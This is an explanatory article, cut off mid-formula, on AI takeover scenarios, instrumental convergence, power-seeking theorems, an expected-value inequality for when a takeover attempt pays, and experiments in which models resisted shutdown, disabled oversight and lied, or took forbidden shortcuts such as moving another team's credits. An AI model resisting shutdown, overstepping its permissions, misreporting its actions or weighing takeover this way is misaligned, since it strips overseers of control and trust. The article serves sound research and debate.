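# AI takeover scenarios: how they depend on the number of systems, their connections and their motives

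## What a takeover scenario assumes about number, connections and motives

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems make the most important decisions about the future, in pursuit of goals that people would not endorse. In some of the scenarios researchers have written, a single program outwits humanity almost overnight, while in others an economy of ordinary-looking automated firms slowly stops serving anyone. The scenarios differ over speed and technical causes, but much of the disagreement comes from three assumptions: how many AI systems take part, what those systems can reach, and whether they intend to harm people.

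The definition specifies only an outcome, so a takeover doesn't require a coup. It is also a takeover if people hand over one decision after another until machines run the police and the factories towards ends that nobody would choose, even if no system ever broke a rule. The definition excludes a dictator who seizes power with obedient AI, because a person still makes the decisions. It also excludes a society that leaves decisions to AI systems whose goals it shares, because the society has delegated those decisions, wisely or not.

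### One dominant system or several

In a unipolar scenario, one AI system, or a group acting as a single agent, becomes dominant. In a multipolar scenario, several powerful systems coexist and none can dominate the rest. The best-known treatment of the unipolar case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and two of Bostrom's terms recur throughout the debate. A "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. An AI with such a lead could make itself a singleton, but either can exist without the other. The holder of the lead might decline to use it, and governments could in principle form a singleton by treaty without any of them ever having had a lead.

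These labels describe how a story ends, not necessarily how it starts. A world of many competing systems can become unipolar if one gets far ahead of the others. Some endings are also hard to label. In a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several superintelligent systems (systems far better than people at practically everything) agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting. Readers usually call this multipolar, but if no party can break the agreement, the systems look much like parts of a singleton.

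### When a thousand copies count as one

It is often hard to say what counts as one agent, and Critch's sectors are an unusual example. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks by seven properties, one of which is "polarity". A risk is single-agent if it comes from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of one AI, and multi-agent if it comes from interactions and nobody can trace the harm to any one participant. This is a sensible way to sort accidents, but it assumes that people already know what counts as one agent.

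An AI developer trains a model once, producing a large set of numbers called weights, and can then run thousands of copies from those weights at the same time. Each running copy is called an instance. A thousand instances may count as one actor or a thousand, depending on what they share besides the weights.

Instances that share weights have the same tendencies and blind spots, so an input that fools one will probably fool the others. But they may be pursuing different goals, because different users give them different instructions. For example, one may bargain for the buyer in a sale while another bargains for the seller.

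Shared goals matter more, but copies whose goals are worded identically may not share a goal. "Keep the power grid running" describes the same outcome for every copy, while "don't get shut down" refers to whichever copy holds the goal, so the copies' goals can conflict. A training process that gave a thousand instances a drive for self-preservation might therefore produce a thousand rivals, unless the drive was to preserve the model as a whole.

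Whether AI instances with a common goal can carry out a common plan depends on their memory and communication. With shared memory, one instance can continue work that another began. If instances have neither shared memory nor a way to exchange messages, a long plan ends when the conversation ends. Copies that reason alike can partly make up for this, because they may correctly guess what the others will do and choose the same obvious moment to act without communicating.

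A short test follows from this. Ask two questions about any group of instances:

1. Would they pursue the same outcome even where it costs some of them, for instance by getting half of them switched off?
2. Can they act on it together, through messages, a common memory or reliable guesses about one another?

AI instances that share an aim and can coordinate count as one actor, however many machines they run on. Instances with different aims count as many, even if their weights are identical. A group with a common aim but no means of coordinating is harder to classify. It counts as many actors when the worry is a joint plan, but as close to one when the worry is that all of them will make the same mistake at the same time.

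A thousand copies of a model that answer letters for unrelated companies and share no memory could hardly conspire, though a flaw in their shared weights could appear at every company at once. A thousand agents (AI systems that plan and act over many steps) built by three different developers may well behave as one actor if they pool their notes and share a single assignment, for as long as it lasts. The test is hard to apply in practice because a specification doesn't show how many separate actors there are. People have to see how the instances behave when their interests conflict, and an operator can quickly change the number of actors by opening a new channel between instances.

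### Three kinds of connection

Number and connectivity are hard to separate because links between agents can turn many systems into one. These links can also spread a fault or bad information from one system to the next. They don't necessarily give any system power over the world, since even a thousand agents that can only write to each other cannot act on anything outside the group.

A takeover scenario also makes assumptions about a system's links to the outside world, such as internet access, money, control of machines, and access to public infrastructure like power and water. These links let a system act on its decisions, and they affect how clever it would have to be to take over. A system that already runs factories and holds bank accounts could manage with much less intelligence than one that starts in a sealed laboratory, which would have to talk or hack its way out and then beat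 everyone with almost no resources.

Society is also connected to AI systems by its dependence on them. A hospital that cannot schedule surgery without an AI has a reason to keep it running even after it misbehaves. One expert consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents while relying on them so heavily that nobody could "just turn it off" to find the fault. In the extreme case, people have already handed over control, so a system doesn't need the ability to seize it.

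A system can have any of these connections without the others. A weather model might be indispensable to airlines without having access to anything. A trading agent might move large sums even though society would not notice if it were shut down.

### Four kinds of motive

Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals or tendencies conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The term is broad, and most of what it covers involves no ill will. Four cases need to be distinguished.

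Hostility is the wish to harm or defeat people for its own sake. It is the typical motive in films but the least common one in the research literature.

Far more often, the harm is a means or a side effect. A system harms people as a means if it disables the engineers who could switch it off so that it can finish its task. Automated factories harm people as a side effect if they use up the drinking water. In both cases, the system may understand perfectly well what people want but have a different goal.

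Fear here means expecting an attack, so that striking first looks worthwhile. The system doesn't have to feel anything. People can also act out of fear, and it can lead two sides into a fight that neither wanted.

Finally, there may be no relevant motive. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly linked systems can combine into a catastrophe even when each part seems to work as intended. Chin also avoids the usual term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

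These four cases are worth distinguishing because different things would stop them. A system that harms people as a means has no reason to continue once the harm no longer serves its goal. Credible reassurance may calm a fearful system. Removing the benefit or offering reassurance would not work on a hostile system, which people would have to contain or defeat. If no motive is behind the harm, there is nobody to deter or reassure, so people have to change the arrangement that causes it.

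### Seven scenarios compared

The table applies these distinctions to seven prominent scenarios. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Critch wrote six of them. The seventh, the "brain in a box", is the story most readers remember of the many in Bostrom's book. Each plot includes the number of systems. The writers did not classify their stories by connection or motive in the terms used here, so the table marks entries as "inferred" where they go beyond what the plots make explicit.

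| Scenario | What happens | Number | Connection | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (Bostrom) | One system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes control | One | Few links at first; it has to gain them (inferred) | Harm as a means or side effect (inferred) |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Several systems leap ahead within months, run whole industries and exhaust what people need to live | Several, with a pact to divide territory | To one another and to industry; people soon depend on them | Harm as a side effect |
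| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Systems pursue easily measured targets while human influence drains away | Many | To police, firms and factories; deep dependence (inferred) | None relevant (inferred) |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Systems make the world look good on their sensors, and finally seize the sensors | Many | To most of the economy, and to the instruments that people use to check on it | Harm as a means of protecting the readings |
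| Production Web (Critch) | Automated companies maximise output for years, at the expense of human survival | Many | To one another through trade, and to industry | Harm as a side effect |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Systems that learned to seek influence behave well until a crisis, then stop obeying | Many | To most of society; failures cascade between systems | Harm as a means to influence |
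| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | AI improves gradually everywhere until one system buys enough computing hardware to outrun the rest | Many, then one | To markets and computing hardware | Harm as a means (inferred) |

The last column doesn't list hostility for any scenario. Even the brain in a box doesn't require it, because a system with the goal of maximising production, or some stranger goal, has enough reason to stop people from interfering. That scenario is the only one with a single system from beginning to end.

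These assumptions also trade off against each other. The brain-in-a-box scenario starts with almost no connections, so it requires a system of extraordinary ability. Slower scenarios require less ability because people have already given the systems factories, money and authority. But they need a reason why people would keep deploying such systems for years as warning signs pile up. The reason is usually competition between companies and between states.

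Fear is also missing from the column, though the conditions for it are easy to add. In a variant called "automated war", countries give capable AI systems command of their drones and weapons factories. The systems serve their operators' goals well, but they are bad at modelling each other and at judging their own chances of winning. This leads to arms races, and then to wars that the systems had committed to in advance.

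### How experts have weighed the scenarios

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and to divide the probability among possible causes. Of these, 75 replied, and the results appeared in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

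A preprint of the full results put the mean answers at 16% for a single superintelligence, 16% for part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like* and 18% for part 1. War and misuse of AI by people together received 26%, and other scenarios 25%. The question assumed that a catastrophe occurs, so these figures give the relative likelihood of each scenario, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. The 26% is doubtful, because the published summary puts the mean for each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse together should come to at least 30%.

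Respondents disagreed more than the averages suggest. The middle half gave the single superintelligence between 5% and 20%, and at least one respondent put each scenario at 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence since entering the field, although they may only have come to think that other disasters were more likely to happen first.

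The survey's single-system option described an AI "with goals that are hostile to humanity" that quickly becomes capable of world domination, so it fixed number, motive and speed together. A respondent who expected one indifferent system, or one that gained capability slowly, had no obvious option to choose. Adding up Christiano's two scenarios therefore does not show that researchers thought many systems twice as dangerous as one. The survey is best read as a record of how divided the field was in 2020, well before companies began running AI agents in large teams.

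Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with a broader panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

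"Multi-agent risks" was one of the 24 categories, and 109 of the experts counted it among their fields. It covers conflict and collusion between AI systems, cascading failures, new security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust. It was not among the five most severe risks, a list headed by dangerous capabilities, or the five that panellists most often picked as a top concern. The experts put the chance of a multi-agent catastrophe at between 5% and 10% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Under the same precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals against human ones at 9%. The two estimates are too close to show that the panel feared one risk more than the other.

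The middling rank of multi-agent systems may understate the concern, because the study had to separate categories that overlap. One panellist called these systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own, and anyone who agrees will have counted some of the danger under cyberattacks or misalignment. Others rejected the idea that the danger comes from a single system. One expected the next five years to bring a growing number of narrow agents, each optimising something like profit or user engagement, and many smaller misalignments rather than a single decisive one. Another worried less about the first human-level AI arising suddenly than about many such systems later dividing up work faster than people could follow.

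There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The panellists are specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, they rated only the subjects they work on, and people who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than their colleagues. The percentages also can't be compared with those from 2020, because a $100 billion loss falls far short of a takeover. The panel also finished before the most relevant incident to date, in which an OpenAI model escaped containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. News of the incident broke a week before Axios reported the panel's findings on 27 July 2026, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

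## Why a system that is not hostile might still seek power

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is closer to what researchers have in mind than the many fictional machines that hate people. It kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks disconnection would put the mission at risk. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", acts out of hatred. It has wiped out humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

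The argument goes back to 2008, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop the same basic drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as "instrumental convergence". Some things, like money, access or staying switched on, help an agent achieve almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Researchers call these instrumental goals because the agent pursues them only as a means to something else.

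### How an ordinary goal leads to conflict

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of an AI system whose only goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as it can over the coming decades. Money would help, since the system could use it to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Staying switched on would help even more, because the system can't prove theorems while it is off. It would also have reason to keep its current goal, since fewer theorems would be proved if engineers retrained it to care about chemistry.

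People can switch the system off or retrain it, and they use electricity and computers that it could put toward searching for proofs. A weak system can do little about this, but one powerful enough to overcome their resistance has a reason to stop them from interfering and to take resources they rely on, even though it has no feelings about people.

The argument depends on the system having a long-term goal. A system whose goal is to produce one proof in the next ten minutes has no use for a fortune. The argument also doesn't apply to some goals, such as doing nothing. Bostrom described a system that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded, but this follows only if the system values even tiny gains in certainty and gives up almost nothing to get them.

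The argument also assumes that a highly intelligent system could keep pursuing a goal as narrow as proving theorems. Bostrom defended this assumption as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals, and would revise them to make them rationally and ethically coherent. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way. These examples show that high intelligence and dangerous goals can occur together, but not that they are likely to in a machine that people have trained to behave well.

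An objection to one proposed instrumental goal may not apply to the others. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might decline to improve itself, because it couldn't be sure that its improved successor would keep the same goals. His argument doesn't weaken the case that an AI would try to avoid shutdown.

### Carlsmith's three prerequisites

A system won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions that must hold before an AI "goes rogue", meaning it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend.

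The system has to have agency, meaning that it makes plans and sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to understand the world well enough that some of the plans it considers involve taking power. Being able to write a plan isn't sufficient, since a language model can write a decent business plan on request without following any plan of its own.

**Motivation.** The system has to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A coding assistant with ten minutes to finish a task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for building systems with unlimited time horizons, but expects customers to want AI that can help a company grow over five years or manage a retirement portfolio. Long horizons could also arise by accident. For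 example, a system that learned to be harmless might take this to include preventing harm in the distant future.

A system has an incentive to go rogue only if it prefers its best rogue option to its best alternative. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how she feels about breaking in, how likely she is to get caught, what would happen to her if she were, and how good her life would be if she kept the job instead.

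Carlsmith thinks that AI development is on course to satisfy the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, and that existing agents already meet many of them. The incentive conditions are much less certain. He says that writers on AI risk have often skipped over them, as he did in an influential 2021 report.

### When an attempt would pay

Carlsmith presents the incentive conditions in words and diagrams, but a simplified version fits on one line. Let p be the probability, in the system's own estimate, that a takeover attempt would succeed. The attempt pays if

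p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > (value of cooperating)

The system's own goals determine the values of success, failure and cooperation. For the theorem prover, for instance, these values would depend on the number of theorems proved. Suppose success is worth 100 to a system and failure is worth 0. If cooperating is worth 50, the attempt is worth making only if p, its probability of success, is above 0.5. If cooperating is worth 5, p only has to be above 0.05, so a system that has little to gain from working with people should try even a plan that fails nine times in ten.

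In general, the threshold for p is the value of cooperating minus the value of failure, divided by the value of success minus the value of failure. If a penalty lowers the value of failure from 0 to −100, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for the contented system and from 0.05 to 0.525 for the discontented one.

Whether a system seeks power also depends on what it must do to get it. If it dislikes lying, and every route to power involves lies that lower its payoff by 20 whether or not it succeeds, then the contented system from the first example will seek power only if p is above 0.7. If it needs partners with different goals, it has to share the gains with them, which lowers the value of success.

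The inequality has no term for hatred, and a system can satisfy it without hating anyone. Hatred could raise the value of success, but a hateful system that expects to lose still does better by cooperating. Fear lowers the value of cooperating, since a system that expects people to destroy it whatever it does has nothing to lose by seeking power.

People can intervene by changing the same terms. Carlsmith distinguishes "option control", which changes what a system can do and the consequences of doing it, from "motivation control", which changes what it wants. Societies use both against theft by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. Neither has to be perfect, provided that together they make the system prefer its best honest option to seeking power.

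All these numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that trained models choose by weighing expected values this way. The inequality is most useful for checking AI takeover scenarios. Anyone who proposes one should be able to give a rough value for each term and explain it.

### Why the classic argument assumes an easy win

Bostrom and others who made the classic argument rarely had to go through this calculation. Carlsmith suggests this is because they had in mind a single superintelligent system that can take over the world very easily and by many different routes.

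Both parts of that assumption make a takeover attempt more likely. If winning is easy, the probability of success, p, is close to 1, so the consequences of failure hardly affect the decision. If there are many routes, the system can find one that its scruples allow. A system that won't lie, for example, looks for a plan without lies, or for one that doesn't quite meet its own definition of lying. The decision then depends on whether the system prefers controlling the world to cooperating. If p is 0.99 and the system values success at 100 and failure at 0, it attempts a takeover unless it values cooperating at 99 or more. Even a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to put the value of cooperating below 99.

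If p is 0.3, cooperating has to be worth only 30 to keep the system from attempting a takeover. The argument for takeover may still hold, but it now depends on details that the classic argument could ignore: whether a failed attempt would lead to deletion or just to retraining, how strong the system's scruples are and whether it can find a way around them, and what people offer it in return for good behaviour.

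Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if AI capabilities escalate extremely quickly, the first superintelligent agent would be able to take over easily. But by the time that agent arrived, slightly weaker systems would have spent some time strengthening computer security and testing the monitoring at the company that built it. Unless development had already become centralised, rival companies would also have systems not far behind.

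These safeguards depend largely on other AI systems, which creates another danger. Carlsmith thinks that by default people will end up in a "global vulnerability condition", where they stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or are actively restricted from doing so. This could happen without a single dominant system, since several systems could be capable of going rogue, together or separately.

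Scenarios that require several rogue systems need more explanation, however, than the classic argument, which requires only one. There has to be a reason why all the systems are misaligned, and why they join forces or, if they act independently, why they all rebel within the same period. The longer that period, the more time people have to deal with one rebellion before the next begins.

### Pinker and LeCun on the drive to dominate

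The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reject the argument at an earlier stage. Pinker argued in a 2015 essay that fears of AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence in general. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). On this view, people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals that competed for rank. Machines have no such ancestry, and intelligence by itself is only a means of reaching goals, so there is no reason to expect machines to want dominance.

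Pinker's argument is a convincing answer to AM, but not to Omohundro and Bostrom, who never relied on a drive to dominate. They claim that a system with some other goal would work out that power is useful. Pinker's separation of intelligence from motives is also very close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from that thesis, because a system whose intelligence doesn't determine its motives won't necessarily be kind.

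In a public exchange in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the point with a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is switched off, so anyone who might switch it off is an obstacle, whether or not the robot was given an instinct for survival. LeCun replied that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. This is a better objection because it accepts that survival can be useful to a machine and disputes whether anyone would build one with the sort of goal that makes it dangerous.

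Pinker also argues that people design these systems and can regulate them, and that a company that unleashed a catastrophe would ruin its own business. Bales and colleagues answer that developers may be unable to foresee which goals a system will learn. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system try a task repeatedly and adjust the system according to how well it scores, without specifying how to do the task. One team rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Another team trained a system to gather apples and avoid monsters. It also learned to collect shields, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

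Both faults were harmless and easy to see. They are enough to answer the claim that well-meaning engineers will simply give a system the goal they intend, but they don't show that training tends to produce the long-term, open-ended goals that the argument for takeover requires. LeCun's doubt on that point is reasonable, and Carlsmith partly shares it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. An agent moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as follows:

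Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it made the best possible choices, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula averages over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. It subtracts R(s) because power should reflect only what the agent can still achieve, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state is powerful if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

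Turner and colleagues proved two main results. First, a state that offers all the options of another state and some extra ones has more power under most reward functions. "Most" here means that, among all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, more favour the state with more options than favour the other. Second, when an agent has to choose between two separate regions, moving to the one with more options is usually best.

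A toy example shows how this applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is "off". There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. With a hundred possible end states, each with a different reward, "off" would get the highest reward in only one of every hundred assignments. An agent with randomly chosen rewards would therefore usually do best by avoiding shutdown, even without a survival instinct.

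An earlier model of resource use, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), divides the universe into regions, and an agent tries to maximise the total value across all of them. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it strips out the resources whenever they would produce more value elsewhere. If it does care about the region, but only up to some limit c, it still strips out the resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

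In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doesn't dispute the proofs but argues that they don't establish that a catastrophe would follow. Even if power would help agents reach their goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, much less that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open, and only conjectured that these extend to seizing resources at others' expense.

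Thorstad also objects to counting shuffled rewards, because engineers don't choose rewards at random. A person who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's moral values would favour something other than helping, but we can't infer from this what a decent person will do. Similarly, in the model with regions, the designers decide how much the region where people live should count, and if they make it count for a lot, the agent moves resources into it. It is also odd that the agents in these models are supposed to be wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to reflect on why they shouldn't.

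One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents should want to go there. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting them in another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the result about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

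In a partial reply, a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings in training would give a system different internal goals, and that most of those goals would favour seeking power. Thorstad notes that this goes well beyond what they proved. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow's more sceptical conclusions about instrumental convergence have a similar weakness, because he assumed that an AI's desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. Bales and colleagues point out that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will really have.

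The theorems show that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without any special wish to survive. This supports one part of the argument, that staying on is useful. They don't establish how likely a takeover would be to succeed, how much a system would lose if it failed, or how well it would do by cooperating, so they aren't enough to determine whether the inequality holds.

### What models do when told to stop

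If the argument is right, AI models might already show some sign of it, and in 2025 they seemed to. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of simple maths problems and found that some models sabotaged the mechanism that was about to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then looked into the causes. According to *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), ambiguous instructions and the wording of the prompt could explain much of the behaviour.

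The prompt's wording matters in other experiments too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes models that disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The researchers had given these models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". This shows that the models could do these things, but the researchers had come close to asking for them.

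Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much the ending of a prompt can change a model's answers. The prompts covered 76 scenarios about matters such as evading shutdown, hacking and self-replication. One version of each prompt ended with a short text that stressed finishing the task without interruption and preserving the ability to act. Another ended with a text that demanded transparency and forbade resisting shutdown. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B Instruct proposed or endorsed power-seeking strategies in 81.69% of its answers with the first ending and 2.82% with the second.

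The gap was smaller in models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so much of what the test measures is probably obedience. The test also had no neutral prompt, and it scored what models wrote, not what they did. It shows that users can switch this behaviour on and off, but provides little evidence about how models behave when nobody is pushing them either way.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to find out by giving ten models seven realistic jobs in a computer terminal, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, like taking credits from another team or disabling a shutdown control. The models could find the shortcut by looking around, but the prompt didn't suggest it. They took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5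 had none. The total includes some versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut and left the approved procedure available, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs.

The experimenters then changed one condition at a time. When they blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, models took the shortcut 37 times out of 210, up from 4, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Neither telling the models that the task was critical nor raising the stakes to an existential level made a difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the job.

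The inequality roughly predicts this, because blocking the honest route lowers the value of cooperating and leaves the value of the shortcut unchanged. But we would also expect it from a model that just tries hard to finish its work, and the transcripts suggest that explanation. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed on review, the model tried the official route first. One model, GLM-5.1, moved 500 credits out of another team's budget and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The researchers found no sign of coherent planning against users' interests.

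The largest test of shutdown itself is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which interrupted seven recent models partway through recorded software tasks and asked them to stop, 63,000 times in all. Some requests were plain orders, while others mentioned an emergency or a budget that was running out. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their real operator. They failed to comply in between 0.8% and 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

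Without the signature check, the figures were much higher for most models. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read as they worked. The right response is to ignore these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
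| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests to stop that it couldn't verify and none of those that it could. This looks more like caution about strangers' orders than self-preservation, though most of the models that kept working without a signature check didn't explain why. Gemini's results show that obedience also carries a risk, because a model that stops whenever anyone tells it to is easy to sabotage.

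Suspicion doesn't explain every failure to stop. In recorded sessions with real software developers, about 60% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these made up less than 1% of all responses. Some failures were due to confusion. In nearly a fifth of those that the researchers could classify, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Other agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One model, Kimi, took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry to apply its fix. These cases resemble the theorem prover on a very small scale, because the agent keeps going for the sake of its task.

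*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. The rating does not mean that the risk is small. The paper judges that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. It adds that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly.

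*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, describes growing evidence that AI systems can undermine human control, but still rates their capabilities as too limited for an actual loss of control. It takes this judgement from the February safety report, which also estimated that the length of tasks agents can handle was doubling about every seven months, so the judgement was already becoming outdated by the autumn.

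The experiments also barely test Carlsmith's motivation condition. Biyani and colleagues tested goals that came from the prompt, whereas the argument for takeover is mainly about goals that a system picked up in training and would pursue for months or years. Their test starts only when the request to stop arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

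## How mutual suspicion could start a conflict

An AI that preferred peace might still attack people if it expected them to attack first, and people might shut down a harmless AI because they feared it. Political scientists call this problem between states the security dilemma. One country builds up its army for defence, and its neighbour, unsure of the purpose, builds up its own in response. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look the same.

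Both conditions could hold between people and a capable AI. Suppose an AI copies itself to an outside server so that it can keep working if its owner deletes it. The engineers who find the copy can't tell whether it is a backup or an escape. If they respond with closer monitoring and a faster off switch, the AI can't tell whether this is a precaution or a plan to delete it. Each side also has a lot to gain by moving first, because an AI can't retaliate once it is off, and neither can people who have lost control of their computers and weapons.

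Game theorists often describe this situation as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, so a hunter who doubts the other's commitment goes after a hare instead. Cooperation is stable if both expect it, but so is hunting hares separately if both expect that. Peace is harder to maintain in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. Reassurance can be enough to keep the peace in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs.

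The people involved may also fear one another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the security dilemma to the United States and China. A government can count a rival's missiles but not its AI capabilities, so both countries could go to war expecting to win. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate a rival's nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also expect a race to weaken safety practices, making it more likely that both countries lose control of what they build.

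### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI with broadly human abilities or better would gain by seizing control. The model, published in January, has two players: one AI and a single human authority. At each time step the AI earns a reward r, and there is a chance p that people shut it down permanently. (In the previous section's inequality, p was the chance that a takeover succeeds. Here a takeover always succeeds.)

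The AI can also confront people, for example by disabling its off switch. This costs it C once, after which it collects r at every later step with no risk of shutdown. As in the power-seeking theorems, a discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The incentive to confront, Δ, is the value of confronting immediately minus the value of never doing so:

Δ = [−C + γr / (1 − γ)] − [r / (1 − γ(1 − p))]

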